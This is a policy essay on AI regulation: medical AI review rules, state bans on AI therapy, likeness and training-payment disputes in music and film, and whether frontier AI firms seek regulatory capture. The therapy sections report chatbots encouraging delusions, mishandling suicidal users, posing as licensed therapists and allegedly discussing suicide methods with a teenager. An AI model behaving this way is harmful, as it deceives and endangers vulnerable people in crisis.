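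By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted sandboxes for health-care AI, and seven more states had bills pending, according to Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, worries that once a system is admitted, the company may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

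### Does a doctor's check make AI safer?

In a *JAMA* opinion piece in August 2026, the oncologist and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors rejected the usual assumption in this dispute that a doctor plus an AI system is safer than the AI system alone. They argue that AI rivals or outperforms doctors at diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which is "an art", though that distinction may matter little to a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis.

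Some trials support Emanuel. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on their reasoning, barely ahead of the 74% for doctors who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the doctors who could use it often didn't accept the better answers it gave them.

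Reviewers can also agree with AI too readily, a danger known as automation bias. The American College of Physicians cites it as a reason for caution about AI, but it is a reason to doubt compulsory review as well, because a doctor who approves every AI recommendation adds a fee without improving safety. Relying on AI may weaken doctors' skills too. In a Polish study published in 2025, doctors who had grown used to AI help with colonoscopies found growths in 22% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28% before AI was introduced.

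But these were written cases and a narrow visual task. In real clinics in Nairobi, Penda Health and OpenAI tested a system that warned clinicians about possible mistakes during nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The combination of human and machine seems to have reduced errors, although patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries and OpenAI was studying its own product.

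People using AI models to assess a medical problem did much worse than the models did alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a medical problem and asked what was wrong and where to go for help. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People using the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many left out important details or didn't know which suggestion to believe.

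The models in all these studies are now well behind the best available, so the studies probably understate what AI can do. But the Oxford result reflects the people as much as the models. It suggests that regulators should test whether Doctronic's system can get the right facts from a patient who may not know which ones matter, which a score on tidy written cases can't show.

### Bans on AI therapy

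Therapy is harder to test than prescribing because somebody can check a prescription's dose, while a bad conversation may do harm over weeks.

In 2025 Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy, and other states have followed. Illinois lets therapists use AI for notes and scheduling, but AI may not talk to clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions. Two other approaches restrict much less.

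| Law | What it forbids | What it still allows | Highest penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | Offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it | Self-help material, and AI for a therapist's paperwork | $10,000 |
| Nevada (2025) | Offering AI designed to provide mental health care, or saying that AI can provide it | AI for administrative work | $15,000 |
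| Utah (2025) | Mental health chatbots that hide that they are AI, or companies that sell what users tell them | AI therapy with disclosure | $2,500 |
| California (AB 489, in force since 2026) | AI that implies it has a health-care licence | Health advice from AI that makes no such claim | Depends on the licensing board's powers |

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, campaigned for the state's ban. In an unusually frank announcement, the state said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of its behavioral health providers. The trade's spokesman told the governor that both motives played a part.

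Illinois's ban applies to AI products that companies offer as therapy. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT isn't marketed as a therapist, so it stays available, although huge numbers of people tell it their troubles. Ash, an app built for therapy, stopped serving people in Illinois. The ban may therefore move people from a product designed for therapy to one that isn't. It protects therapists' title and market much better than it protects people who will talk to whatever chatbot is available.

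### What therapy chatbots do to people

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained on therapy conversations they had written. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and put another 104 on a waiting list. Among the people with depression, those who used Therabot improved by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale after eight weeks, compared with 4.2 points for those on the waiting list. About half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, but the rest is still large, roughly what one might hope for from a human therapist.

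People who know they are on a waiting list may also feel worse because of it, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is. Staff also supervised Therabot. They read the messages and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. Those 28 interventions are the best argument for supervising therapy chatbots, but because the supervision worked, they are weak grounds for a ban.

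Other systems have responded badly to people in a crisis. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested language models and commercial therapy bots with messages from imaginary clients who were suicidal, delusional or otherwise in trouble. The models responded inappropriately about a fifth of the time. Some encouraged delusions, and some answered a practical question without addressing signs that the person asking might be about to hurt themselves. The human therapists in the study responded appropriately more than 90% of the time.

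Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to bots on Character.AI, where users create chatbots that play characters. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that one of the bots had presented itself as a licensed therapist. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

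Individual cases can't show how often this happens or whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users at the time, that was 1.2 million people a week. Most would surely have had these thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. But at that scale even a small difference in how a chatbot answers could determine whether many people live or die, and a trial of 106 people, like Therabot's, would not detect it. If a chatbot caused one death for every 10,000 users, there would have been about a 1% chance of such a death in that trial.

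### The people who see no one

Roughly half of Americans with a mental illness get no treatment in a given year. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot study with Heinz, says the country has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If each provider could treat 100 of them a year, the other 1,500 would have to wait, pay someone unqualified, or manage alone.

Most of these people are in the position of those on Therabot's waiting list, who did worse than its users, so a therapist is the wrong comparison for them. But for someone in immediate danger, the alternative may be a crisis line or a relative, and both could be better than a chatbot that agrees that nobody would care. Average results and results in a crisis need separate tests, because a system could help most of its users and still be unfit to talk to the few who are suicidal.

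Bans also discourage the companies that are most willing to be tested. Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, closed its app in 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization. No state ban caused the closure, but a company already struggling to get authorization will find it harder to raise money if it would still be shut out of Illinois once authorized.

### Bots that claim a licence

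Pennsylvania has taken a narrower approach by suing Character.AI over bots that claimed to hold medical licences. Whatever the courts decide, this complaint is easier to defend than a ban on AI therapy because, like the amended New York bill, it doesn't restrict chatbots that don't misrepresent themselves.

Character.AI can say that its bots are fictional and that it warns users not to rely on them. That defence is reasonable for a bot playing a wizard, but weaker for one that tells a distressed person it is a real psychiatrist, because that claim is designed to make the person disregard the warning.

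Doctors support rules like this. The California Medical Association backed AB 489, and the AMA says AI can augment physicians "but don't call it doctor". Doctors gain a little from protecting the title, but much less than they would from keeping the work for themselves.

### The rules against the eight features

| Feature | A doctor must approve every AI decision | Illinois's therapy ban | Rules against false licences |
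|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Everything from heart attacks to routine refills | Products sold as therapy, but not general chatbots used for it | False claims only |
| 2. Human comparator | Seldom | None | Hardly needed |
| 3. Route to approval | None if the rule is permanent | None | Not needed for honest bots |
| 4. Milder means | Checking a sample, as Utah plans | Disclosure, crisis tests or supervision | Is the milder option |
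| 5. Who enforces it | Often boards made up mostly of doctors | A state department | A state or its licensing boards |
| 6. Who gets paid | The doctors who approve | Therapists | Nobody much |
| 7. Review date | None in the AMA's June demand | None | None, but little need |
| 8. Against-interest backers | None obvious | None obvious | None obvious |

Compulsory approval looks bad in this table mainly because of the word "every". It is a good rule for a new system, or for a task where mistakes kill quickly, and Utah was right to start with it. The state could improve its scheme by publishing now the rates of harmful disagreements that would move Doctronic to phase two or send it back. Then neither the company nor the doctors could adjust the standard after seeing the results.

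The therapy ban responds to a real danger but targets the wrong products. A better law would apply to any chatbot that many people confide in, whatever its maker calls it. The state could require each new version to pass a test of how it responds to people in crisis. The test could include both single messages and conversations that last for days, and compare the chatbot's answers with those of trained crisis workers. Companies could then earn permission to offer treatment through supervised trials like Therabot's. Such a law would have covered the chatbot that Adam Raine used, and it would do very little for therapists' income.

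## Performers, writers and record companies

Most complaints about AI in the arts are about consent, ownership and livelihood, though some concern harm to the public, such as scams that use a cloned voice. Musicians want payment for recordings that AI companies copied, and actors want to keep their jobs. These are respectable reasons to want a rule, but they aren't safety reasons, and people who present them as safety reasons invite suspicion.

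Campaigners often combine four claims: people should control copies of their own voice and face, AI companies should pay for the works they train on, studios should keep hiring humans, and the public should know what is real.

### Rent, property or compensation

A property right lets its owner refuse a use or charge for it, while a rent depends on keeping competitors out. Compensation makes up for a loss that someone wrongly caused, so it should be about as large as the loss.

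Suppose a voice actor earns $40,000 a year from advertisements. One company clones her voice and sells it to her clients, and she loses $10,000 a year. Another trains a model on thousands of actors and sells a pleasant voice that resembles nobody's, and she loses another $10,000. The difference between her claims is easier to see if each AI system is replaced with a person. A mimic who impersonated her in advertisements might well have to pay her. A newcomer who had learned the trade by listening to her and a thousand others would owe her nothing, and a rule that kept the newcomer out would give her a rent.

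The comparison isn't perfect, because no newcomer can listen to every advertisement ever made or serve every client at once. The AI company also copied the recordings onto its computers, and copyright law restricts copying.

| Claim | Would a human competitor owe the same? | What the money mostly is |
|---|---|---|
| Control of one's voice and face | Often | Property, or compensation for misuse |
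| Payment for training | Not for listening, but often for copying | Disputed |
| Jobs for humans | No | Rent |
| Honesty about what is AI | Yes, since fraud is illegal for everyone | Harm to the public avoided |

### Laws on voice and likeness

Performers had a legal right to their own voices before generative AI. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Bette Midler could sue over a Ford advertisement in which another singer imitated her, and a jury later awarded her $400,000.

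Tennessee, home of much of the country music industry, passed the ELVIS Act unanimously in 2024. State law already protected a person's name and likeness from unauthorized commercial use, and the act added voice. It also lets people sue the makers of software whose main purpose is to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. This may help a singer who can't afford a lawyer, but it has little to do with stopping scams.

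The federal NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a similar right. People and companies would be liable for making or distributing an unauthorized digital replica, a computer-made copy of someone's voice or appearance (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but Congress had not passed it by late November.

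The best argument for these laws is that a replica of a singer's voice can harm her in ways an ordinary competitor can't, by taking work from her or making her seem to say things she never said. AI companies can still offer any voice that isn't a real person's, so the right restricts competitors little and any rent is likely to be small.

The best argument against them concerns free speech. In *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that NO FAKES would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. Suppose a video earns a platform $2 in advertising, and leaving it up carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 payout. The expected cost is $500, so the platform will remove the video even if it is 99% sure that the video is a lawful parody. The bill exempts some replicas on free speech grounds, but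 that won't help much if the platform removes the video rather than find out whether it qualifies.

S&P Global (2026) reports that the bill's backers include major technology firms as well as Hollywood and the recording industry. The technology firms may benefit from the bill, even though their support appears to go against their interests. Large platforms can afford software that finds replicas, while small rivals may struggle to buy it. Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill* adds that the bill would override future state laws on replicas, so the firms would have fewer sets of rules to follow.

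According to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, a licence for a replica could last no more than 10 years. This limit looks more like protection for performers than for the businesses around them, because a young singer couldn't sign away her voice for life. Rights that pass to heirs are harder to defend as protection, because the dead singer gains nothing from them, though they may spare the family some distress. Tennessee gives heirs control for ten years after a death, and for as long afterwards as they keep using the likeness commercially.

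### When deception is the selling point

Supporters of NO FAKES often talk about deception. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reports that Mitch Glazier, who heads the record companies' trade association, said 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes. The bill's lead sponsor spoke of "scammers and online predators" in a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. In Yandle's terms, Glazier's argument resembles the covert form of coalition, in which a business makes the moral case itself.

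Criminals do clone people's voices to ask their relatives for money. But fraud is already a crime, and someone who ignores that law is unlikely to buy a licence. The duty on platforms to remove replicas would help more, for example against fake advertisements in which a celebrity recommends an investment.

Asking whether a clear label would satisfy supporters of a restriction helps show what they want. A song labeled as an AI imitation of a famous singer no longer deceives anyone. The singer would still object, and she may be right, but her complaint would be about property rather than deception.

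### Who should pay for training

Suno and Udio sell AI systems that turn a written prompt into a complete song with vocals. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Sony, Universal and Warner, sued both for training on their recordings without permission. Suno has admitted in court papers that it trained on nearly every decent-quality music file it could reach on the open internet, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Both companies rely on fair use, an American doctrine under which courts decide case by case whether copyrighted work can be used without permission. WDEZ reported that they also called the suits an attempt to stifle competition.

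The labels have a strong argument. Suno couldn't have built its product without recordings, it charges for the product, and its songs compete with the ones it copied. Film-makers and advertisers have to pay for the music they use. If AI companies don't, musicians will have less reason to record new music.

The other side can answer that a payment today can't encourage anybody to record a song in 1975. Economists would therefore call much of the payment for old recordings a rent. But the same is true of the income from an old house, and most people think the owner may charge people to live in it. The stronger objection is that if nobody can train a music model without licences from three large companies, those companies can decide who enters the market. Suno, which had raised $250 million by late 2025, may be able to afford the licences. A later start-up may not, so Suno could end up protected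 from competition in a market it entered without a licence.

Courts haven't settled the question. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. In a dispute over song lyrics, a court dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

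Even a complete victory wouldn't replace many musicians' incomes. Suno has more than two million paying subscribers. If each paid $10 a month, they would bring in $240 million a year. If Suno divided half of that equally among 40 million recordings, each recording would earn its owner $3 a year. A label with four million recordings would receive $12 million, and a singer who owned 50 would receive $150.

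### What the labels accepted once AI companies paid

In their 2024 complaints, the labels said AI music would "directly compete with, cheapen, and ultimately drown out" human artists. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Both labels now license recordings to train models that generate new music. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called the Suno deal a victory that "benefits everyone", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

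A record company can consistently sue an AI company for using its music without permission and later sell it a license. But a licensed AI song competes with human musicians just as much as an unlicensed one, so the fear of drowning out artists evidently didn't rule out accepting AI music for a fee.

The terms partly address that fear. Streaming services divide a pool of money according to how often people play each song, so every AI song that reaches them takes a share. Universal's deal keeps Udio's songs on Udio's own platform, while Warner's lets Suno's paying users download songs, up to a monthly limit. Universal may have been more worried about its artists, but it also receives a large part of the streaming money, so the restriction doesn't show whether Universal was acting out of concern for its artists or for its profit.

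So far the dilution seems small. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that AI tracks made up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams.

Universal and Sony, which have no deal with Suno, sued it again in September 2026, listing 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports their claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train its latest models on unlicensed music. Sony has settled with neither company, which could mean that it objects more firmly on principle or that it wants more money.

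It is unclear how much of the settlement money reached artists. The financial terms of Universal's deal are secret, and the American Federation of Musicians, a union, says none of the proceeds from either label reached the musicians whose recordings were licensed. The union sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, arguing that its contract requires payment when a label puts recordings to a new use. Universal replies that the clause applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate. Both labels have asked the court to dismiss the case, and Warner accuses the union of using the lawsuit to gain an advantage in contract talks.

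Warner told its staff in September that its artists and songwriters would share in Suno's subscription revenue, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026). Some may still receive no cash, because labels pay artists advances and recover them from later royalties. If an artist still owes $80,000 and earns $5,000 from an AI deal, the label could keep the $5,000 and reduce the debt. The Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group, asked Universal whether it would do this with the money from its Udio settlement, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. A label that says it is defending artists should be able to say how much it paid them.

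### Union contracts bind only the people who sign

The Writers Guild of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, and requires studios to disclose when material they give a writer came from AI. The 2026 contract keeps these terms. According to the WGA, it also requires a studio to notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and lets the guild ask to discuss payment.

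A guild official had told the guild's magazine, Written By, "We refuse to allow AI to steal our work." The right to a meeting falls well short of a right to refuse. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers have to bargain for rights that a novelist might claim as the copyright owner.

SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract goes further. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several terms that protect consent. From July 2027, producers of new films and shows will need an actor's permission to dub a performance into another language with a digital replica. They also can't use a replica during a strike to do work that an actor could refuse. Over 90% of those voting approved the contract, though only about 19% of eligible members voted.

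Other terms protect jobs from "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look human but don't copy an identifiable person. Before the talks, observers expected the union to demand that producers pay into a fund, for using a synthetic, whatever a human actor would have earned. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI character Tilly Norwood. They agreed instead to use a synthetic in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract doesn't define. If they break the agreement, the union can seek damages larger than a human actor's pay.

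The producer must also show that the synthetic performer adds more than a replica of a real actor would. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the two have much the same capabilities, but that a replica comes from a union performer with rights to consent and payment. The requirement therefore protects performers' income, and he was open about that.

He expects the process to take about a month. Suppose an actor would cost $2,000 for a small role and a synthetic performer would cost $200. The producer would save $1,800 with the synthetic performer, but a month's delay could easily cost more, so the actor gets the job. Part of the extra $1,800 pays for the actor's time, and anything above the least the actor would have accepted is a rent.

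This contract term is still easier to defend than a law with the same effect. The studios agreed to it in return for a four-year contract. A film-maker who hasn't signed can cast Tilly Norwood in every role, so viewers who want cheaper films can have them. The deal differs somewhat from an ordinary private bargain because American labour law lets the union negotiate for every actor at a company and exempts much of its bargaining from competition law. The studios may also come to want a law that imposes the same costs on film-makers outside the contract, which viewers would have much more reason to object to.

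### Famous names, working artists and newcomers

A famous performer has a voice worth copying, so a likeness right can bring in money as well as prevent abuse. Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, urged Congress in a newspaper essay to pass NO FAKES (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Agents take a share of what their clients earn, and a star with a licensed replica could appear in several films at once. That would benefit the star and the agent at the expense of actors who would otherwise have had those parts.

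Few companies would bother to clone an unknown actor or session guitarist, so working performers need minimum pay, hiring terms and a share of licensing money more than a likeness right. Many don't want to stop AI. Tiffany Red, a Grammy-winning songwriter, told Planet Money that no good songwriter fears losing work to AI, but she wants to know what share of a settlement she would get if one of her songs was used. SAG-AFTRA has also backed AI safety bills that do little for its members' pay.

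Labels own large catalogues, so they gain from payment for training even if their artists don't.

Hobbyists, independent musicians and some established producers make songs with AI. They want cheap tools and control of what they make. When Universal settled with Udio, Udio immediately stopped letting users download their own songs, and many paying users objected, according to Newsday. Like the patients in the imaginary town, each user has only a little at stake, and nobody represented them in the negotiations.

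### Where the eight features fit badly

| Feature | Likeness laws | Payment for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Copies of real people | Works used in training, even if the model doesn't compete with them |
| 2. Human comparator | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| 3. Route to approval | The person's consent | A licence, if the owner will sell one |
| 4. Milder means | Labels, or a ban on fraudulent and sexual replicas only | A fixed fee that owners can't refuse |
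| 5. Who enforces it | Courts, though platforms make most decisions in practice | Courts, when owners sue |
| 6. Who gets paid | The person copied, heirs, agents and labels | Copyright owners, who may or may not pay artists |
| 7. Review date | No end date for the right itself | None |
| 8. Against-interest backers | Technology firms, though the largest may gain | None obvious |

Comparing error rates makes sense for prescriptions but not for a cloned voice, because a more accurate copy does more harm. An AI company also needs a person's permission to use their voice and can't earn it by passing a test. The sixth feature, payment to a rule's backers, counts against a safety rule. But paying the holder is the purpose of a property right, so that test would count against every copyright and lease.

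These rules are better judged by whether the money goes to the person whose work or voice the company used, and whether a newcomer who uses nobody's property can still compete. The NO FAKES Act does fairly well on both. Requiring payment for training does worse, because the record labels collect the money and any one of them can refuse a licence.

American law already has a milder arrangement for songs. Since 1909 anyone has been able to record their own version of a published song without permission, for a set fee. Congress could create a similar licence for AI training and decide who gets the money. For some kinds of online radio, the law gives 50% of the royalties to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to session musicians and singers. If Congress used the same split for training, session performers would get $5 million of every $100 million an AI company paid.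 But musicians would lose the right to refuse, and some care more about that than about their share.

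## AI companies that ask for regulation

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers to medicine, law and music, but they are incumbents in the market for AI models. Their leaders have repeatedly asked governments to regulate that market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Critics have since suspected that the leading developers want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

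The suspicion that AI companies ask for regulation to limit competition is reasonable. Licensing is the strictest way to control entry to a market, and Altman asked for it when ChatGPT was less than six months old and had few serious rivals. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson warned in 2023 that licensing would shield large AI companies from competition. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

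OpenAI wanted to exempt smaller projects, which critics often leave out. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days after Altman's testimony, proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold, including most start-ups, would need no licence or audit. But a start-up would have to cross the threshold to compete with OpenAI's best model, so it would need a licence just as it became a threat to OpenAI.

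### When a large company gains from its own costs

Whether a large developer profits from an expensive rule depends on how many customers it gains from rivals that the rule puts out of business. If a law requires developers to spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork, for example, a large developer comes out ahead only if those new customers add more than $10 million a year to its profit.

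| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Annual profit before the law | $2 billion | $5 million |
| Cost if the law covers everyone | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | $10 million (10% of revenue) |
| Cost if the law starts at $500 million in revenue | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | $0 |

If the law covers everyone, the small developer goes from a $5 million profit to a $5 million loss, and closes. If half of its sales move to the large developer, which keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the large developer gains $15 million and is $5 million better off after paying for its own compliance. With the revenue threshold, the small developer stays open and the large one is $10 million worse off. The large developer would therefore be acting against its own interest if it supported the law with the threshold.

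A large developer's support for a rule that would require it to spend $10 million is weak evidence of a safety motive if it already spends that much. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a former congressional staffer who said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to adopt the same practices.

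### What the laws require

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish basic information about each new model of that size, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. If its revenue is also over $500 million, it must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise puts its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue.

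These laws exempt newcomers, which reverses the usual pattern. The Clean Air Act, for example, exempted old power plants and left new ones to pay for scrubbers. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, would therefore be a poor way to shut out start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made much the same argument in his reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He is right that the law's threshold exempts start-ups. But Anthropic had published its own safety plan since 2023, so the law added little to what it already did, and its endorsement is only modest evidence of danger.

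Sacks's other complaint, about the number of state laws, has more merit, because even an exempt company may have to pay lawyers in several states to confirm that it is exempt.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that go further, none of which Congress has passed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to what Altman wanted in 2023 and the most likely to help incumbents, because a company with several models on sale can withstand a six-month wait for the next one, while a start-up waiting to sell its first could run out of money.

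### How thresholds go wrong

A threshold can discourage growth. Suppose a developer has revenue of $499 million and keeps 20% of each extra dollar. If crossing $500 million adds $10 million in costs, the developer needs about $50 million more in sales to break even. Luis Garicano and colleagues found that unusually many French firms stop at 49 employees, because several labour rules begin at 50. But AI companies that reach $500 million are usually growing much too fast for this to deter them, and a legislature could phase in the duties.

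Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. A company like that could train a dangerous model and have only the lighter duties, so the exemption that is the best answer to the accusation of capture also weakens the protection.

The computing threshold may also miss some of the world's most capable models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on frontier AI mostly assume that companies make models more capable by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier,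 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. California also counts later stages of training, and it isn't clear whether McCandlish's figure does. If it does, the state's duties for each new frontier model don't apply to those Claude models, and a rival could build something similar without coming under the law at all.

Rent-seeking is harder to tell from genuine safety motives when the rules affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Publishing a safety plan is no harder for their developers than for anyone else, but other duties burden them more because they can't recall a model that people have downloaded or monitor its use. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators later limited this to copies that the developer controls. Strict duties of this kind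 would benefit companies that keep their weights private, but they might also benefit the public, since nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

### What companies asked for in public and in private

When Altman toured the world in 2023 calling for regulation, OpenAI had already been trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. That June, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Lawmakers later made several of the changes OpenAI wanted.

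In May 2023 Altman asked senators to introduce licensing for AI. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been responding to a change of opinion in Washington. Either way, a company that wanted licences to keep out competitors would have wanted them more in 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just shown how close competitors were.

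Anthropic's record is different, but it did ask for SB 1047 to be weakened before concluding that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the policies Anthropic had been promoting, such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports, were not enough. He then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture. By November he was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Other leading developers do not seem to think Amodei's rules would enrich them.

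Most of the known political money on AI has gone toward opposing strict regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict state AI laws and wants a single national framework, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars more into its own political funds. By comparison, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

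### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei and colleagues studied how this influence works. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

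| Channel of influence | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by proposing which risks to discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and working with academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for expertise and fame | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

Most of these channels don't require anyone to ask for a favour. The former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The staffer also said that companies may fund academics who already agree with them, rather than pay anyone to change their mind. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

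Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had been captured. The majority feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three mentioned that AI policy could be used to affect competition. Two of those three doubted this was happening. One said developers hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses, and the other said barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

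Both reasons are weaker now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $140 million. Experiments, staff and data add a great deal to that, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the final training run is a lower barrier than the expert supposed. As that barrier falls, a regulatory barrier becomes more valuable to incumbents.

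The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that rules on AI safety run a serious risk of capture. Like the licensed professions, AI companies have far more at stake in a rule than any member of the public. They also employ many of the people who understand the technology and control access to the models a regulator would need to test.

### Safety as a way to avoid rules

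These conditions can just as easily lead to rules that are too weak. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety research to steer regulators away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described the science of testing AI as "nascent". In 2024 Amodei gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge are concerned that a company can do good safety work and still benefit when lawmakers wait for more of it.

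Amodei had a point in 2024, because locking a bad test into law may be worse than having no test. But if the companies also develop most of the tests, they have a lot of influence over when the science of testing matures.

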